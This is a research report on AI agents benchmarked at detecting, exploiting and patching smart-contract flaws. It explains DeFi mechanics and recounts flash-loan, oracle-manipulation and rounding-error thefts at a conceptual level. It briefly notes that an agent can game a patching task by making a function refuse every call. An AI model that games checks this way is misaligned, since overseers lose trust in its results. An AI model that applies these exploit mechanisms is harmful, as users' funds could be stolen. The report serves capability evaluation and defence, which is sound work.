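# Does success on shallow bugs predict success on deep logic flaws? Evidence from AI agents and smart contracts

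## Smart contracts, flash loans and how AI agents are tested on them

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The program runs when someone sends it a transaction, and it follows its code without an intermediary. Ethereum's guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, compares it to a vending machine, which releases the item when the buyer inserts the right coins, so the buyer doesn't need to trust a shopkeeper. Many smart contracts hold money, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the total at more than $100 billion in open-source crypto assets. Because no bank can reverse the payments, a mistake in the code can make users lose their savings within seconds, usually permanently.

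Researchers now use past mistakes of this kind to measure what AI systems can do in computer security. The mistakes range from shallow bugs, such as a single missing permission check, to deep logic flaws that can be found only by considering several steps, contracts or prices together. It is an open question whether an AI system that does well on shallow bugs will also do well on deep flaws.

### Pools, prices and oracles

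Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts instead of through banks and exchanges. These contracts often call one another. For example, a lending contract may accept a token (a unit of value that another contract tracks) as security for a loan, and may get the token's price from a third contract.

Much of the trading goes through pools. A trading pool is a contract that holds reserves of two tokens, which depositors supply in return for a share of the fees. A trader pays in one token and takes out the other. Nobody quotes a price, because the price follows from the reserves. Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum, uses the best-known rule, the constant-product formula:

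x × y = k

Here x and y are the two reserves, and a trade must leave their product k unchanged (apart from a fee of 0.30%, which the pool keeps). If a trader pays in an amount Δx of the first token, the amount Δy that comes out has to satisfy (x + Δx)(y − Δy) = xy. The note *Uniswap and Constant Product Market Makers (CPMM)* solves this for what the trader receives:

Δy = y × Δx / (x + Δx)

In a pool with 1,000 units of token A, 1,000 of token B and no fee, a very small trade exchanges one A for about one B. A trader who pays in 10 A receives 1,000 × 10 / 1,010, or about 9.9 B, which is 0.99 B for each A. A trader who instead pays in 500 A receives 1,000 × 500 / 1,500, or about 333 B, which is 0.67 B for each A. The pool then holds 1,500 A and about 667 B, so the next small trade gets about 0.44 B per A, less than half the starting price. The price change depends on the size of the trade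 relative to the reserves. In a pool with a million of each token, the same 500 A would move the price by about a tenth of one per cent. When a pool's price differs from prices elsewhere, other traders can profit from the gap, and their trades push the price back.

A contract cannot look up anything outside the blockchain, so it gets the prices it uses from a source called a price oracle. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) describes oracles as third parties that collect data about the world and send it to the chain. A contract can also take its price from a trading pool on the same chain. In both cases, the contract acts on the price it receives, even if that price is wrong. Price manipulation means distorting a price that a contract relies on in order to take value from the contract. The paper cites a count of 41 such attacks on oracles in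 2022, with losses of $403.2 million.

### All or nothing

One blockchain transaction can contain a long series of operations across many contracts. Either all of them take effect or none do, a property called atomicity. If the last operation fails, the network discards the earlier ones too, and the sender loses only the processing fee, known as gas.

Atomicity makes flash loans possible. These loans have no counterpart in ordinary banking, because they require no collateral and the borrower must repay within the same transaction. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025), a Bank of Canada staff paper, describes how they work. The borrower's contract requests a sum, the lender's contract sends it, and the borrower's contract carries out its planned operations and returns the money, usually with a fee. If the repayment falls short, the whole transaction fails,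 including the lender's payment. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, 2023) explains that a borrower who does not repay therefore never received the loan. As a result, the lender has no reason to ask for collateral or the borrower's name.

Most flash loans serve routine purposes, such as profiting from a price difference between two markets, swapping the collateral behind an existing loan, or refinancing a debt at a better rate. The first flash loan on the lending platform Aave, in January 2020, was for about $33. Mandin counts about 10 million flash loans in 2024, worth more than $2 trillion in total. Thieves also use them, and Saggers and colleagues found flash loans in 45 of roughly 150 DeFi attacks on a public list. In these attacks, the loan supplies the capital to exploit a flaw that already exists. A weakness that only a very rich trader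 could once have used is therefore open to anyone who can pay the fees and work out the steps.

### Agents and the three tasks

In this field, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a contract, writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools and manages the loop, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or the open-source OpenCode. Any score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran the same models in several scaffolds and found that scores changed by up to five percentage points, enough to reorder a ranking.

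Test designers have settled on three tasks. In detection, the agent must name the flaw in a contract. In exploitation, it must produce a working attack in a simulated copy of a blockchain. In patching, it must repair the code so that the attack fails and the contract still works as intended. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm from 117 flaws in 40 security audits, includes all three tasks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also includes all three and uses 541 real attacks. SCONE-bench, by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, tests only exploitation, on 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025.

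Benchmarks can score detection quite differently. EVMbench measures recall, the share of the flaws found by auditors that the agent also reports. It does not penalize false alarms, because the graders cannot reliably tell them from real flaws that the auditors missed. Huang and colleagues give credit only if the agent names both the right type of flaw, out of five, and the right function.

Exploitation tasks vary even more. In CyberChainBench, the agent is told the type of flaw and the affected function at the start, so that the benchmark measures writing attacks separately from finding bugs. In SCONE-bench, the agent is given the contract and must also find the flaw, so percentage scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

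An agent asked to patch a contract can block any attack by making the vulnerable function refuse every call, so Huang and colleagues replay past legitimate transactions alongside the original attack and require the legitimate ones to succeed. Most contracts on a blockchain cannot be changed once published, and only 94 of the 541 cases met the conditions for the patching task.

### Forks, profits and dates

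Testers can stage an attack safely on a fork, a private copy of a blockchain's state at a past moment. Peng and colleagues took theirs one block before each real attack, so the pools hold the reserves they held then and the other contracts are in place, but the agent can't affect real money. EVMbench instead runs its contracts on a clean local chain, sometimes with stand-ins for the contracts that would surround them in real use. This is a reasonable way to test a bug inside one contract, but it is less suitable for a flaw that depends on the state of a market. OpenAI lists the clean chain among the benchmark's limitations.

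On a fork, the natural score is profit. Xiao and colleagues count an attack as a success if the agent ends with at least 0.1 more of the chain's own currency than it had at the start, a floor that rules out trivial gains from small price differences. They also add up the simulated takings in dollars. Huang and colleagues compare the agent with the historical thief:

score = min(agent's profit / original attacker's profit, 1)

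An agent that takes $40,000 where the real attacker took $100,000 scores 0.4, and one that takes $300,000 scores 1. A few cases hold most of the money. In CyberChainBench, the median attacker made $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. A dollar total therefore mostly reflects how an agent did on those few cases, while an average of ratios gives a small theft the same weight as a huge one.

Agents in SCONE-bench start with a million units of the chain's currency, so they seldom need to raise capital, which real attackers often do with a flash loan.

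A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Security firms publish detailed accounts of most large thefts, so a model's training data may include the answer to any case from before its cutoff, a problem researchers call contamination. Researchers usually address this by reporting later cases separately. Peng and colleagues went further and gathered 22 incidents from after the release of the models they tested, reasoning that developers finish collecting training data before they release a model.

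### Why this field suits the question

Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts because the code and transactions are public, software handles every transfer without human involvement, and a successful attack produces a measurable sum of money. In most of computer security, a flaw's value is hard to estimate because it depends on guesses about how many people run the software, what an intruder would do once inside and how much the repair would cost. Peng and colleagues note that smart contracts are also deterministic. The same starting state and transactions always give the same result, so a machine can check an agent's attack by rerunning it, without anyone having to judge whether the plan sounds plausible.

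SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench both draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public repository of runnable reconstructions of hundreds of past attacks. The two benchmarks are therefore not independent samples of real-world flaws, and anyone collecting training data could have included the repository's contents. Nearly every case in CyberChainBench fits within a single transaction, so it contains almost no attacks that unfold over days, such as the capture of a project's voting system.

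Easy cases far outnumber hard ones among the incidents that remain. Huang and colleagues had a language model sort their incidents by the effort a working attack would take. It labelled 42% easy, meaning a single step that someone could write in under half an hour, and 47% medium. It labelled only 11%, about 60 cases, hard, meaning a chain across several protocols that would take more than two hours. Easy cases also take less work to build and check, since there is less of the surrounding market to reproduce. A developer who wants a quick estimate of a new model's ability will therefore rely mostly on easy cases.

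Research on older bug-finding tools gives some reason to distrust that reading. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) compared 127 major attacks with the kinds of flaw that five automated tools could look for. About 95 of the attacks, with 88% of the $2.3 billion in damage, involved kinds of flaw outside the tools' scope. The tools' usefulness on a few familiar patterns was very little evidence of how they would do on the rest. Language models are far more flexible, so the same may not be true of them.

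Deep flaws can cause very large losses. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied 50 of the most severe attacks of 2022 to 2025, which cost $1.09 billion, and found that many combined several weaknesses. The lending platform Euler lost $197 million in 2023 although its code contained none of the common bugs. But the same study shows that a simple mistake can also be expensive. A single wrong setting during an upgrade cost the Nomad bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, $190 million.

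Broader figures are just as mixed. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, sorted 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026 by root cause:

| Root cause | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and phishing | 57 | $3.4 billion |
| Access control | 30 | $994 million |
| Price manipulation | 43 | $666 million |
| Logic errors | 37 | $298 million |
| Flash loans | 5 | $266 million |

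Stolen keys and phishing, which need no flaw in a contract, cause the largest losses by a wide margin. Price manipulation, logic errors and flash loans together account for $1.23 billion, more than access control, but access control failures cost more per incident. These labels describe causes and are only a rough guide to depth. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the complexity of a case and the amount stolen, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. Deep flaws still matter because they account for many of the largest losses from contract code, and because checking for familiar patterns is least likely to reveal them.

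AI developers have committed to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability, known as capability thresholds. If success on shallow bugs predicts success on deep logic flaws, a large set of cheap tests on shallow bugs can show when a model is approaching a threshold. If it does not, those tests could make a model look weaker or stronger on deep flaws than it is, and a developer would have to test deep flaws directly, with only a few dozen cases available.

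## What makes a bug shallow or deep, and what "predict" can mean

A shallow bug sits in one function or a short stretch of code and matches a well-known pattern. Depth is harder to define because it combines at least five properties, and real flaws often have only some of them.

### Five properties that depth combines

Two of the properties are the number of steps an attack needs and the number of contracts it involves. These numbers often rise together, but a long attack can stay inside one contract, and a flaw in how two contracts interact may take only one call to exploit. The difficulty tiers in CyberChainBench mostly follow these two numbers. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign the tiers from a working reconstruction of each attack.

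The need for economic reasoning is a separate property. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang et al., 2023) describes a common mistake in which a contract calculates an asset's price by dividing one of a trading pool's balances by the other. A reviewer who knows this pattern can spot it in a line or two of code. To profit from it, an attacker also has to work out how far a trade would move the pool and whether the gain would exceed the cost. A flaw that is shallow to identify can therefore be deeper to exploit.

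Some flaws depend on what the designers intended. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Redacted Cartel, a project whose token contract let owners authorize another person to spend a set amount of their tokens. After each payment, the contract should have reduced the spender's allowance, but it calculated the new allowance from a different person's. The mistake was one wrong name in one line and involved no market or second contract. The code ran without errors and broke no general rule of programming, so a reviewer had to know what an allowance is for to see that the line was wrong. Auditors missed the bug in several rounds of review before an ethical hacker reported it and received $560,000.

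The fifth property is rarity in training data, which can change while the code stays the same. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, which audits smart contracts, notes that few people in the industry regarded rounding mistakes as a serious risk in 2021. In 2023 a rounding flaw let attackers empty the lending platform Hundred Finance, and the same flaw was later exploited in several other projects, including Sonne Finance in 2024. The training data of a model trained in 2025 could therefore include many more accounts of such attacks than that of a model trained in 2021. Huang and colleagues suspect a similar effect with reentrancy, a much-discussed type of bug that their agents identified more reliably than any other.

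An agent could be good at long sequences of calls but poor at inferring what a contract's designers wanted, or the reverse. Either weakness could cause a low score on "deep" flaws, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### The five root causes in CyberChainBench

Benchmarks seldom record all five properties. They usually record a type of flaw, and Huang and colleagues use five types:

| Type | Share of 541 cases | What is wrong |
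|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | The contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is incorrect, whatever prices it receives from outside. |
| Price manipulation | 23% | The contract relies on a current market price that an attacker can distort within one transaction. |
| Access control | 18% | Someone without permission can use a privileged function, or the developers left a deliberate back door. |
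| Input validation | 17% | The contract does not properly check the values that a caller supplies. |
| Reentrancy | 9% | The contract calls another contract before it has finished updating its own records, so the other contract can call back and act on outdated figures. |

Huang and colleagues assign each bug a type according to the function where a repair would go, while the difficulty tier describes the attack. If a missing permission check lets an attacker manipulate a price, they count the case as access control, because the smallest repair is to add the check. Their definitions therefore don't support treating access control and input validation as the shallow types and price manipulation as the deep one.

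The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues used an AI agent to annotate the cases, then reviewed all 541 by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the recorded type or function. Some of these involved the distinction between accounting errors and price manipulation. The agents they tested also struggled with this distinction, and their most common confusion was mistaking accounting errors for price manipulation. This is understandable when a contract's faulty arithmetic affects a price, since both labels are partly correct.

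Accounting error, the largest type, is also very broad. It includes numbers too large for their storage, rounding mistakes, wrong fee formulas and violations of a protocol's business rules. Two recent thefts show how much errors of this type can differ.

### Cases that strain the distinction

Truebit, a platform that runs heavy computations for other digital assets, lost $26.2 million on January 8, 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*, which reports an analysis by the blockchain research firm Chainalysis, attributes the loss to an integer overflow in the formula that set a token's price. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed amount of space, and an overflow occurs when the result of a calculation exceeds the largest value that fits. The stored number can then wrap around to a small one, like a car's odometer returning to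 zero.

Integer overflow is a textbook bug, and four of the five scanners that Chaliasos and colleagues tested look for it. But very few people were in a position to recognise it in this contract. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reported from the same analysis that the contract had been on Ethereum since 2021 without published source code. Anyone inspecting it had to work from the compiled machine instructions, which lack the names and comments that help a reader follow a program. Chainalysis said that unpublished source code reduces scrutiny from researchers and excludes contracts from many programmes that pay people to report bugs.

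Missing source code may hinder an AI agent less than a person, because tools can turn the compiled instructions back into rough source code, which a model can read quickly. In CyberChainBench, 116 of the 541 cases have no published source. An agent that fails on one of these may have failed to read the code, even if the bug is simple.

On November 3, 2025, attackers exploited a far less conspicuous mistake, a rounding error, in Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Xiao and colleagues put the loss at more than $120 million. Contracts calculate in whole units, so they must round many results up or down, and developers usually round in the contract's favour. Balancer's code rounded in the wrong direction in one place. A single error of this kind may be worth one wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's currency and far less than a cent.

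Trail of Bits had reported the rounding behaviour four years earlier, in October 2021, while reviewing a related kind of Balancer pool. It gave the issue "undetermined severity" because it couldn't establish whether anyone could exploit it there. In September 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that attackers later emptied, but the shared mathematics library that contained the flaw was outside the scope of that review. Trail of Bits explains that a tiny error can become profitable in a pool that holds little money and has particular settings. The bug was deep because working out those conditions was harder than finding the faulty line.

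Security firms disagreed on the type of flaw. Trail of Bits calls it a rounding error. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) calls it price manipulation, made possible by a loss of precision. Halborn attributes the theft to improper access controls. Halborn is probably wrong, because Trail of Bits worked with Balancer's team after the attack and BlockSec also traces the theft to rounding. Still, the three accounts would place the same incident under three of CyberChainBench's five types.

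Reentrancy bugs also vary in how much code a reviewer must examine to find them. In the simplest form, the outside contract calls back into the same function, and a reviewer can see the danger by checking the order of a few lines. The callback can also enter a different function that relies on the same records, or a different contract. In the read-only form, the callback changes nothing in the first contract, but a third contract reads an outdated figure from it and acts on that figure. A reviewer who examines only the first contract may find nothing that looks dangerous. CyberChainBench gives all four forms the same label.

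### What scanners could catch before AI agents

Earlier research on automated tools used a more practical distinction, between flaws that a scanner could detect and those it could not. Zhang and colleagues collected vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022, mostly from contests in which independent auditors compete to find bugs before a project launches. They kept the 385 that a remote user could exploit and compared them with the kinds of bug that 37 existing tools and methods could detect. They counted a bug as detectable if any of the 37 covered its kind, assuming that the tools never missed anything. Even by this generous standard, 306 of the 385 bugs (79.5%) were undetectable.

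The tools failed mainly because they check general rules, such as whether a transaction can call back into a contract before an earlier call to it has finished, while most of the missed bugs broke a rule specific to one kind of financial service or one project. *SmartInv* (2024) surveyed bugs for which projects had paid rewards and found a similar proportion. Of those bugs, 81% were functional, meaning that the code does something other than what its designers intended. These percentages probably overstate how rare simple bugs are in newly written code because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, developers may have run scanners before the contests and fixed what they found.

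Chaliasos and colleagues ran their five scanners on the attacked contracts and found that the tools could have prevented 11 of the 127 attacks and $149 million in losses. All 11 were among the collection's 13 reentrancy attacks. The tools performed well on that one pattern, which researchers had worked on for years.

The scanners did much worse on other simple bugs. In eight attacks, outsiders could reach functions or data that should have been internal, and five more attacks involved other access control failures. At least one scanner checked for each of these kinds of error, yet none caught any of the 13 cases. A missing permission check is the standard example of a shallow bug, but a program can identify one only if it has information about who should have permission. Missing logic or a missing check was the most common cause of attack in the collection, with 42 cases, and none of the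 five tools could detect it.

Tools that work from rules written by a person looked more promising. Chaliasos and colleagues estimated, but did not test, that such tools might have stopped 47 of the attacks, with losses of about $1.1 billion, if someone had written the right rules in advance. But an error in the lending platform Compound's interest calculation survived nine rounds of auditing and formal verification, which checks code mathematically against written rules. Attackers then took more than $80 million, according to Zhang and colleagues.

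*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) explains why flaws in business logic "lack universal detection patterns". The mistake is usually a missing rule, and which rules a contract needs depends on its purpose. For example, the lending platform Euler had a function that let users give away part of their deposits. It checked that the user had enough to give, but not that the remaining deposit still covered the user's debt. The same function would be harmless on a site that only takes donations.

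LogicScan is designed to recover the missing rules from other people's code. It uses a language model to extract the checks from 43,749 long-established and active contracts, then looks for functions in a new contract that lack the checks similar functions usually have. It flagged 94.3% of the vulnerable cases in a set of past attacks and raised false alarms on 7.1% of widely used contracts. A flaw with no universal pattern can therefore still have a pattern within one kind of service, such as lending. The method is less useful when a project does something new, because there are few similar contracts to compare it with.

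Research can also make a deep type of flaw easier to find. Zhang and colleagues sorted the bugs that scanners couldn't detect into seven categories and described how most of them work. They then used the descriptions to audit live projects, where they found 15 serious, previously unknown bugs and earned $102,660 in rewards. Test sets have been slower to change. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing collections such as SmartBugs-Curated concentrate on bugs that tools can detect. A model's score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds flaws in business logic.

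Bugs that scanners could in principle detect were not noticeably easier for people to find. Zhang and colleagues used the number of audit contest competitors who independently reported each bug as a rough measure of its difficulty. Of the detectable bugs, 52% were each reported by only one auditor, compared with 54% of the bugs that scanners could not detect. The easiest detectable bugs may have been removed before the contests began, which would narrow the difference.

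The categories that scanners could not detect differed more clearly. In 75% of the price-oracle manipulation cases, only one auditor found the flaw, compared with 43% of the cases in which a contract failed to keep identifiers unique. The 75% is imprecise because the contests included only 16 cases of price-oracle manipulation. It is still consistent with what happened after launch, since price-oracle manipulation made up 6% of the contest bugs but 34% of the real-world exploits that scanners would have missed.

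A bug's type therefore gives some information about its difficulty, but not enough to sort individual cases. Price manipulation is harder than average for human auditors, while the accounting error label covers both Truebit and Balancer. The difficulty tiers are a better guide to how hard an attack is to write, but a poor guide to how hard the flaw is to find. GPT-5.4 assigned the tiers after seeing the finished attack, so a bug like Redacted Cartel's, which involved one wrong name and a very short attack, could count as easy even though several audits missed it.

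### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that shallow success predicts deep success can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

**Equal success rates.** On this reading, an agent that solves 60% of shallow cases should solve about 60% of deep ones. To test it, researchers need to give the same agent both kinds of case with the same tools, time and hints, and then compare the two percentages. A gap like the one Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 on detection, 43% on easy cases and 28% on hard ones, counts against it. Small samples make near-equality hard to establish. If an agent solves half of 60 hard cases, the 95% margin of error is

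1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points in either direction. CyberChainBench has only about 60 hard cases, so it can reveal a large gap but cannot rule out a moderate one.

**The same ranking of agents.** Suppose three agents solve 80%, 60% and 40% of shallow cases, and 25%, 15% and 5% of deep ones. The rates are far apart, but the order is the same, so a developer could use the cheap test to decide which model to examine first. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

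ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. A high ρ can mislead when the agents differ greatly in general ability. If two rankings of ten agents differ only in that the top three are reversed, Σd² is 8 and ρ is still 0.95. The strongest models matter most to a developer worried about dangerous abilities, so the evidence has to include several strong models and show that both rankings put them in the same order.

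"Predict" can mean that an agent's pass or fail on shallow bugs settles whether it will pass or fail on deep ones, which may be all a developer wants to know. This involves two inferences, and either can be wrong while the other holds. The reassuring one is that an agent that fails the shallow test will also fail the deep test. This is somewhat plausible for exploitation, because every attack requires the agent to read code, call contracts and correct its own errors. A single agent that failed the shallow test but passed the deep one would count against it, unless the shallow failure was due to a faulty tool or a refusal to cooperate. The alarming inference is that an agent that passes the shallow test will also pass the deep one. Agents that pass the shallow test but fail the deep one would refute the alarming inference but not the reassuring one.

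The number of agents limits both conclusions. If ten agents fail the shallow test and all ten also fail the deep one, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This calculation treats the agents as independent. Successive models from one company share methods and data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

**Deep success after a delay.** Agents may be poor at deep flaws today and reach the present shallow success rate some months later. If S(t) is the best shallow rate at time t and D(t) is the best deep rate, the claim is that

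D(t) ≈ S(t − L)

where L is a roughly constant delay. A low deep score would then show only how much time is left. Even a short delay would matter, given that the agents in Xiao and colleagues' tests went from exploiting 2% of recent cases to 56% within a year. That figure combines simple and complex cases, however, so it provides no estimate of L.

Researchers would need separate shallow and deep scores for several generations of models, and the delay would have to be similar each time. If the best agents reached 50% on shallow cases in January and 50% on deep ones in July, L would be six months at that level, but one such pair could not show whether the delay was stable. Reusing the same test cases also makes contamination a problem, because more of the attacks predate a newer model's knowledge cutoff. If researchers use fresh cases for each generation, the new set may be easier or harder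 than the old one, which could look like a change in ability.

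## What flash-loan and oracle-manipulation incidents required

News reports often call a theft from a smart contract a "flash-loan attack" or an "oracle attack". Either name can cover anything from a missing permission check to a flaw that a reviewer could find only by studying several markets together. To judge how deep a flaw was, it helps to ask which assumption failed and how much a reviewer would have had to examine to notice it.

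### Capital, movable prices and false reports

A flash loan is a source of capital, not itself a flaw. *DeFiFusion* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected 225 confirmed price-manipulation attacks from 2020 to 2026. It describes flash loans as a typical means of attack but traces the root cause in many cases to the contract's own logic, such as using a price from a single moment instead of an average over time.

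The flaw in such a case is that the contract relies on a real market price that someone can manipulate, though the oracle may report that price accurately. A false report is a different flaw, because the contract receives a price that matches no market. Someone may have forged the report, or the code that produces it may be wrong.

Lending platforms show why both are dangerous. A platform usually lends only up to a fixed share of the value of the borrower's collateral, known as the collateral factor. If c is that factor, q the number of tokens deposited and p the price that the platform uses, then

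largest loan = c × q × p

*DeFiScope* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.75 as an example of the collateral factor, c. A deposit of 100 tokens worth $1 each then supports a loan of up to $75, and a borrower who takes the full amount and never repays loses $25. If the platform mistakenly values the tokens at $2, it will lend $150, and the borrower gains $50 by not repaying. Ignoring costs, defaulting becomes profitable once the platform's price is more than 1/c times the true price, which here means more than a third too high. The arithmetic is the same for a manipulated price and a false one, but a reviewer has to look in different places to find the cause.

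### Prices that an attacker could move

Cream Finance, a lending platform on Ethereum, lost $130 million on October 27, 2021. It accepted a token called yUSD as collateral and calculated the token's price itself. Zhong and colleagues explain that the attacker raised this price by transferring a large quantity of another token to a particular contract. Cream then lent far more than the yUSD was worth.

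The failed assumption was that nobody could gain by giving tokens away. A reviewer who read only the contract that received the tokens would have had little reason to worry, since a donation adds to its balance, and one who read only the lending code would have seen an ordinary price calculation. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to work out how a donation to one contract would change a price in another, and who could then borrow against that price.

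UwU Lend, another lending platform, lost $19 million on June 10, 2024, even though its designers had taken precautions against manipulation. It priced a token called sUSDe using the median of current prices and moving averages for a related token in five trading pools. A few extreme values have little effect on a median, and the moving averages stay fixed within a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds at one time. But enough of the current prices moved together to shift the median.

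Zhong and colleagues measured a price fall of 4.2% and a rise of 4.43%, well short of the one-third error in the example above. These small shifts were enough because UwU Lend used the same price to decide both how much to lend and when to liquidate a loan. In a liquidation, a lending platform sells a borrower's collateral at a discount because the collateral no longer adequately covers the debt. The attacker profited because the price differed between the two decisions. A reviewer therefore had to notice that the median's inputs were not independent, estimate how far trading could move them, and work out how the borrowing and liquidation rules would interact at the new price.

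The attack on Makina Finance on January 20, 2026, exploited a more familiar mistake. Makina invests depositors' assets across several blockchains and gives them shares. It bases the share price on the investments' total value, which it calculates with small scripts that its risk managers approve in advance. Rekt News' *MAKINA* (2026) reports that the share price relied on current prices in pools on the exchange Curve, which the attacker distorted with a flash loan. It puts the loss at $4.13 million, while The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026) gives an early estimate of about $5 million from the security firm CertiK.

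Rekt News, whose writers are anonymous, calls the manipulation "textbook" and says six audits preceded it. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Makina Core Smart Contracts* (2026) helps explain how the flaw could remain after so many audits. The firm rated the core code highly for accounting, access control and protection against reentrancy, but its review did not cover the scripts that valued the investments or the choice of which scripts to permit. According to Rekt News, a scope document from another firm, Cantina, also excluded some losses from oracle and pool manipulation.

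In notes for Makina's risk managers, ChainSecurity advised them to consider carefully how someone might manipulate the value of assets such as shares in a trading pool. ChainSecurity had identified the right danger, but someone else was responsible for checking each script for it. Balancer's faulty library had also been outside the scope of a review. An AI agent that receives only the core code would face the same obstacle, however well it understands price manipulation.

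By January 26, six days after the theft, Makina had limited who can trigger a new valuation and how quickly the share price can change. ChainSecurity notes that these safeguards contain the damage from a faulty script but do not remove the fault. A compromised insider could still move the share price by as much as the limit allows.

### Prices that were false from the start

On December 3, 2026, an attacker took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a DeFi blockchain in the Polkadot network. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that the attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a service that carries messages between blockchains. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it.

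Unlike in the attacks on Cream, UwU Lend and Makina, the attacker here did not need to move a market. Larger pools would not have helped, since the price never came from trading. The system's security depended on every accepted price update being genuine, and that assumption failed. EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026) reports that Hydration attributes the fault to Frontier, a software layer that lets a blockchain of a different design run programs written for Ethereum. Checking every line of the lending contracts could have missed the fault, because it lay in the software beneath them.

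The amount at risk was also larger than the amount that left Hydration, because a withdrawal limit blocked some of the money. Antipov (2026), in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*, reports that Hydration used about $4.91 million to repay the fraudulent loans and had not yet confirmed its final loss.

The lending platform Moonwell suffered both kinds of flaw in 2026. In February it lost $1.78 million when faulty oracle code drastically undervalued a token called cbETH and set off mass liquidations, although nobody had manipulated the price. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) notes that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had co-written the code.

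Later that year, an attacker raised the market price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, borrowed other assets against it and abandoned the collateral. White, in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*, puts the theft at around $8.7 million. Even an accurate oracle would have reported the inflated price. Moonwell's mistake was to lend as if it could sell the collateral for roughly the market price. To spot this, a reviewer had to compare the platform's lending limits with MAMO's trading volume, which the contract's code alone does not show. The flaw is the same whether the attacker used a flash loan or their own money.

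False price reports can also originate outside the blockchain. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into the systems that supplied Ostium's prices, made false price reports look valid, and then collected artificial trading profits. Finding such a weakness is ordinary computer security work, and skill at reading smart contracts would help only a little.

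The oracle flaw at Ribbon Finance was a shallow bug. Attackers took about $2.7 million from Ribbon's old contracts in December 2025. Mahasenan (2025) reports that an upgrade on December 6 had allowed any user to set prices for newly added assets. The attack was oracle manipulation, but the flaw was a missing permission check, so Huang and colleagues would probably class it as access control.

### Custom prices and automated detectors

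Zhong and colleagues studied 95 price-manipulation attacks on Ethereum and BNB Chain that caused $381 million in losses. Their list runs from an attack on the lending platform bZx in February 2020 to one on UwU Lend in June 2024, although they describe the attacks as reported over the past three years. In 42 of the attacks (44.2%), the price came from a custom model rather than one of the two standard ones, the constant-product formula and the Stableswap formula that Curve uses. UwU Lend, for example, used a median of pool prices.

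Custom price models are a problem for detectors that look for known patterns. Two earlier tools, DeFiRanger and DeFort, monitor transactions for suspicious prices, and both treat a price as the rate at which one token exchanges for another. DeFiRanger compares these rates at different points in a transaction, while DeFort compares them with a normal range based on past prices. Both methods work well when the price comes from a trade in an ordinary pool, but when a contract calculates a price with its own formula, there may be no single trade whose rate reveals the distortion.

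DeFort and DeFiRanger both missed the UwU Lend attack. The price changes were within DeFort's normal range, and the attacker's complicated deposits and withdrawals made the exchange rates hard for DeFiRanger to track. A third tool, DeFiTainter, which analyses source code, also missed the attack. But DeFort and DeFiTainter both detected the attack on Cream, so a flaw that a reviewer needs broad reasoning to find can still leave a recognisable trace when exploited.

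DeFiScope, Zhong and colleagues' detector, uses a language model to read the code that calculates a price and infer whether a change in token balances would make the price rise or fall. The model doesn't have to calculate the price itself. The tool then compares the result with eight attack patterns, such as a rise in the price of collateral before a loan. It detected 76 of the 95 attacks, compared with 50 for DeFort, 49 for DeFiRanger and 34 for DeFiTainter.

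In one part of the experiment, training on simple cases improved results on more complex ones. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo extra training on 1,000 simulated examples, all from a single constant-product pool. Its success rate on attacks with custom price models rose from 60% to 93.3%, although that training included no custom models.

This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but only for a narrow task. The tool had already selected the relevant code and balance changes, so the model did not have to find the flaw. Zhong and colleagues also report that the training mainly made the model follow the prescribed steps of extracting the formula and then reasoning from it, so the model may have learned more about following this procedure than about prices.

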